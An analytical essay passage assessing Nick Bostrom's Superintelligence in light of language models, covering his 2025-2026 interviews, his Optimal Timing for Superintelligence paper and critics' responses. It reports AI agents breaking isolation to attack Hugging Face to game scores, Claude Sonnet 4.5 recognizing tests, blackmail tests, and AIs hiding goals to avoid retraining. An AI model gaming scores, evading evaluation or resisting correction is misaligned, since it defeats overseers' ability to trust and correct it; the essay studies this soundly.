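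The Hugging Face attack shows what can happen when agents pursue a score hard. According to METR, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had unintentionally been given impossible tasks and looked for another way to get a passing score. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Some cooperated in a recognizably human way, running experiments that risked failing their own task to get information for the group, but this didn't make them safe.

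The Hugging Face attack happened in an unusual setting, since the evaluation required hacking skills, tens of thousands of agents took part, and one of the models was unreleased and is described by OpenAI as highly persistent. The attack is still strong evidence against the durability premise, because the agents understood that it was out of scope and joined it anyway. It is weaker evidence for the full 2014 scenario. Carlsmith noted in December 2025 that nobody had seen an AI reason that its values were alien to ours and that it should therefore take over. The scheming he knew of was closer to gaming a score or trying to survive, and the attack fits that pattern.

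Researchers disagree about how far alignment training carries over to new situations. Lindsey writes that it "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report more encouraging results in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents devise training methods against ten known problems, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger, which is a modest increase. Both findings can be true, since public benchmarks already existed for these ten problems. Nobody has a comparable benchmark for a treacherous turn by a system smarter than its testers.

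Good test results can mislead even now. Neel Nanda says in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored an apparently perfect 0% on Anthropic's tests for misalignment because it realized when it was being tested. Kutasov and colleagues add that Sonnet 4.5 was one of only two released models that Anthropic had trained on scenarios resembling the blackmail test, and that it misbehaved much more often than later models in situations far from that training. A model can recognize a test without plotting, but this still makes a pass weaker evidence of safety, much as Bostrom described in 2014.

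More capable AI may also come from a different kind of system. In a 2026 debate over whether superintelligence would be a "ruthless sociopath", the pessimists were describing future agents that learn mainly by reinforcement and would be much less restrained by imitating people. Bostrom had discussed in 2025 how new training might make AI more alien. One optimistic reply was that relatively harmless language models could do the safety work on these agents. The pessimists answered that plenty of very capable humans could already be doing that work but the overwhelming majority aren't, and that perhaps a thousand times more money and effort goes into making such agents powerful than into making them safe. That answer is hard to dismiss, because a language model that follows instructions will work on whatever its owners assign.

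## How far Bostrom revised his view, and how others judged the book

Bostrom does not seem to have withdrawn any of the main claims of *Superintelligence*. He softened a few after language models arrived and repeated others almost unchanged. He has not revised his ranking of the paths to superintelligence, although language models are directly relevant to it.

| Claim in 2014 | Where he stood by 2026 |
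|---|---|
| Most AIs will be "extremely alien" | Softened for current models, kept for future ones |
| The rise from human-level AI to superintelligence will probably not take decades | Kept, though he now expects AI to have large effects before that rise begins |
| Orthogonality thesis | Kept |
| Simple goals are easier to install than human ones | Softened, in one hedged remark about plain-English instructions |
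| Instrumental convergence | Kept |
| Treacherous turn | Kept, but missing from his 2026 model of safety tests |
| Paths are better if the builders must understand their system | Not addressed |

### The old argument, retold in 2025

The best evidence for how much of his 2014 argument Bostrom kept is *Nick Bostrom*, a 2025 episode of the business podcast Young and Profiting. The host, Hala Taha, asked whether an AI could hide how advanced it was and take over the world. Bostrom answered by summarizing most of that argument, including the vast space of possible minds, the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence (though "not strictly for all goals"). He said an AI with bad goals might hide them so that its developers wouldn't retrain it, and compared this to Volkswagen designing cars to pollute less when they detected an emissions test.

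If anything, Bostrom seemed to think the treacherous turn had become more relevant. Until recently, he said, AI systems were mostly unaware of their context and couldn't plan well enough to behave one way in a test and another afterward. He now saw glimmers of such awareness. Developers often train AIs in simulated environments, so an AI that begins to think about its situation has an obvious reason to suspect it is in one. He thought this suspicion might affect how it behaves.

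Bostrom did change one part of the argument, his account of where bad goals come from. In 2014 he worried mainly that a hurried programmer would install a simple goal. He still mentioned missions that leave something out, but he also told Taha that a system might acquire long-term goals during training without anyone intending it. This explanation fits language models much better, since nobody writes their goals in code. It also lets him drop the premise most weakened by language models, though he didn't put it that way.

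He made this point about unintended goals while discussing "oracles", the book's term for AIs that only answer questions. The book contrasts them with "genies", which carry out a task and wait for the next one, and "sovereigns", which pursue open-ended aims on their own. Bostrom said that language models had in effect been oracles so far. He warned that an AI of any type could turn out to have goals of its own, and that an oracle without safeguards could help someone make a biological weapon or help a dictator find dissidents. He did not call language models a lucky path here, although an oracle sounds like the tamest of the three types. He also noted that developers were already turning the models into agents, citing OpenAI's coding agent Codex.

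Bostrom's view had changed more on whether AI minds would be alien. He told Taha that AI developers had possibly found "a large component of the secret sauce" behind the brain's ability to learn almost anything, and that large transformers show many of the same forms of generality. This is hard to reconcile with his 2014 expectation that most AIs would have cognitive architectures very different from biological ones. But in another 2025 interview, with the channel SciFuture, he discussed (from 54:56) how AI that is human-like now may become alien under new kinds of training. On that view, current models resemble people because of how developers happen to train them.

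Bostrom's view of the takeoff barely changed. He told Taha that superintelligence would come soon after human-level AI, since he saw no reason for progress to stop there.

### Language models and the test of understanding

Language models do badly on the test of understanding that Bostrom applied to the machine routes to superintelligence in 2014. Developers get new abilities largely by adding computing power and data, much as in the brute-force route he disliked, and they can't fully explain the resulting network. Nobody has anything close to the theorems about future behavior that he hoped the mathematical route would provide.

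A defender of language models could argue, with some justification, that understanding mattered in 2014 only as a means to control, and that written reasoning in English offers another means. But people can learn from a model's reasoning what it is doing now, and the theorems were supposed to cover what it would do once it was more capable. Written reasoning is also becoming less informative in the newest models.

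Bostrom doesn't appear to have addressed the mismatch. He has acknowledged the facts behind it, including how little people understand the systems and how closely progress has followed computing power. But he doesn't seem to have said that developers took a route he had ranked low, or that the test was a poor one. He comes closest to offering a replacement in his 2026 work, where he expects much of the important safety research to happen after the system exists.

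### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Bostrom released the working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* in February 2026. It surprised people who knew him mainly as a theorist of human extinction. In it, he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient with severe heart disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that worked as intended might cure diseases and reverse aging, so never building one would also lead to deaths.

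His simplest model gives people alive today an average of 40 more years. It assumes that superintelligence would hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which works out to about 1,400 years. Suppose launching it has a probability $x$ of killing everyone immediately. Launching then raises life expectancy if

$$(1-x)\cdot 1400 > 40$$

which is true whenever $x$ is below about 97%. He generalizes this to

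$$x < 1-\frac{q_0\,m_1}{q_1\,m_0}$$

where $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and $q_0$ and $q_1$ are the quality of life before and after. The limit is very sensitive to how much extra life people get. If superintelligence added only 20 years and didn't make life any better, the limit would fall to 33%.

Bostrom treats the risk as an input to the calculation and tries values from 1% to 99% without saying which is right. Journalists and critics have focused on the high risks that can be acceptable under the calculation, but none of these numbers is an estimate of the danger. He also doesn't connect the calculation to language models. So the paper is not evidence that he thinks AI has become safer, let alone that learning from human text made it safer.

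He then asks how long to wait for safety research. If launching today carries a 20% risk, someone alive now has an 80% chance of getting the long life. If they also have a 1-in-40 chance of dying within the year, a year's delay lowers that 80% chance by a fortieth, or two percentage points. In the simple version of the model, waiting is worthwhile only if a year of safety work removes more than two points of risk. Bostrom expects the fastest safety progress to come just after developers have an AGI-capable system, when they can study it before deploying it. Under many of his assumptions, the best plan, which he summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is therefore to reach that point quickly and then pause for a few months or years.

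The plan depends on the system changing slowly enough for people to examine it. Bostrom imagines researchers probing for failures while they slowly raise its capabilities. A takeoff lasting hours or weeks, which he still thought possible in 2024, would leave little time for this unless the developers could stop it at will. He concedes in a footnote that there may be no single launch, only "a more continuous and distributed process", but he expects the reasoning to still apply.

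His treatment of safety tests is even further from the 2014 book. In one version of the model, a system's chance of failing each test equals its chance of causing catastrophe, whether that is 5% or 95%. Bostrom starts with seven equally likely risk levels that average 50%. Leaving aside any safety work done in the meantime, a single pass lowers the average to about 20%. In the treacherous turn, a dangerous AI that understands its situation passes about as often as a safe one, so the estimate would stay near 50%. The model is deliberately simple, and Bostrom notes that the value of testing depends on the quality of the tests. But he had described the incentive to cheat on evaluations only a year earlier, and including it would have made the tests much less useful.

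The biggest change is in whose interests Bostrom counts. The last sentence of *Superintelligence* presents reducing existential risk as our principal moral priority, "at least from an impersonal and secular perspective", which gives weight to everyone who might live in the future. He had shown in 2003 that very long delays can be worthwhile from that perspective if they make extinction less likely. The calculation in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) counts only people alive now. In a preface to the forum version, he explains that he had planned to analyze the impersonal perspective too but left it for future work that "might never get done". He says he does not endorse the narrower view all things considered, though he thinks it may be one component of a better one. He also writes that the analysis does not by itself imply any particular policy.

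In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls the restriction to existing people a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom publish reckless conclusions and then disown them. He also objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent, and suggests that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. The objection about consent seems stronger, because it holds even for someone who cares only about people alive today. Most people would turn down some gambles that raise their life expectancy, and Bostrom himself notes that few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once. He accounts for this by giving each extra year less weight, which generally lengthens the recommended wait, but adjusting for typical preferences doesn't obtain anyone's consent.

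Häggström is right on the narrower point that Bostrom does not retreat in the paper from his view of the danger. Bostrom still regards extinction by AI as a serious possibility, and he argues that the potential gains may justify taking a considerable risk.

Press accounts tend to be unclear about how far Bostrom revised his view. In *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning* (2025), Al-Sibai wrote that Bostrom had "changed his tune somewhat", though her article also lists aligning AI with human values first among the four challenges he named. In the introduction to a May 2026 WIRED interview, *Nick Bostrom Has a Plan for Humanity’s ‘Big Retirement’*, Levy called Bostrom's new paper "quite a leap" from his earlier dark musings. When Levy asked what had changed, Bostrom called himself "a fretful optimist".

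He was blunter with Max Raskin, in *Interview with Nick Bostrom*. The interview is undated but apparently comes from the first half of 2026, since Bostrom refers to the World Cup final as still to come. He said it was sad that his writing about how things could go wrong still looked plausible, because the world would be safer if he had been wrong. He called the difficulties people were having with alignment "an unfortunate vindication", so he probably didn't think language models had mostly solved the problem.

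### Has the book aged badly?

Most of these critics are responding to the book rather than to Bostrom's interviews. They usually object that he assumed programmers would write an AI's values by hand and get them wrong. They think this assumption has little to do with language models, which pick up values, along with everything else, from an enormous amount of human writing.

Defenders answer that the book also discusses learned values, and that its core argument, from orthogonality to the treacherous turn, doesn't depend on hand-written goals. Critics reply that Bostrom had a quite different kind of learning in mind. He pictured an AI designed to work out what people value, whereas a language model starts by imitating what they write.

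The defenders are right that language models don't refute the core argument, but that argument mostly shows that a catastrophe could happen. Bostrom called catastrophe a plausible default outcome partly because he thought simple goals would be easier to install than human ones, and language models put that assumption in doubt. Anyone who wants to keep his conclusion needs another reason to expect bad goals. The best candidate is that reinforcement learning teaches models to pursue high scores, and there is now evidence that it does. This is a decent argument, but it is somewhat different from the one that made the book famous.

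Critics similarly complain that supporters of the orthogonality thesis defend a weak claim, that any level of intelligence *can* go with any goal, and then argue as if they had shown that the AIs people build will probably have bad goals. Some supporters do reason this way. They say that minds with good goals are a tiny fraction of all possible minds, so developers would need extraordinary luck to build one. The critics' best reply is that the same reasoning would imply that ChatGPT is impossible. Only a minuscule fraction of a neural network's possible settings produce grammatical English, but training finds them because it searches for them instead of picking settings at random.

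This seems right but incomplete, and Bostrom had himself cautioned that the thesis concerns only what is possible. Training can correct grammar because grammar shows up in the output, but a motive may not show up there. Training can select for good behavior on the tasks developers check, but a model with decent motives and one whose only goal is a high score might both behave well on those tasks.

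Another objection is that the book treats AIs as expected-utility maximizers, although neural networks may have "goals" only in a loose sense. This weakens Bostrom's argument that an AI told to make a million paperclips would never stop. But instrumental convergence requires much less than expected-utility maximization, and the models in Anthropic's blackmail tests reasoned as it predicts, although nobody had built them as maximizers.

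Some of the reassurances have held up less well than the book. Around the time of GPT-4, skeptics argued that a treacherous turn was unlikely because developers run a language model as many short-lived copies. They said each copy sees only its own task and can't tell whether that task is real or whether other AIs are checking its work. Since then, Claude Sonnet 4.5 has detected when Anthropic was testing it, and supposedly isolated OpenAI agents have found a way to communicate with one another.

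Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to what Bostrom said in 2023 and 2024 about human-like models. Häggström responds to Bostrom's later views, as expressed in the 2026 paper and hinted at in an October 2025 interview.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who developed much of the early case for AI extinction risk alongside Bostrom, has admitted that language models are more "semi-human" than he would have predicted, which is close to what Bostrom told Bullas. He is still not an optimist. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares call for a global ban on advanced AI, and Bostrom answers that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies" too. The two men now disagree sharply about how fast to develop AI, but this has little to do with their shared surprise at language models. Yudkowsky expects superintelligence to be fatal anyway, and Bostrom's calculation would give the same answer for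 any kind of AI that carried the same risk.
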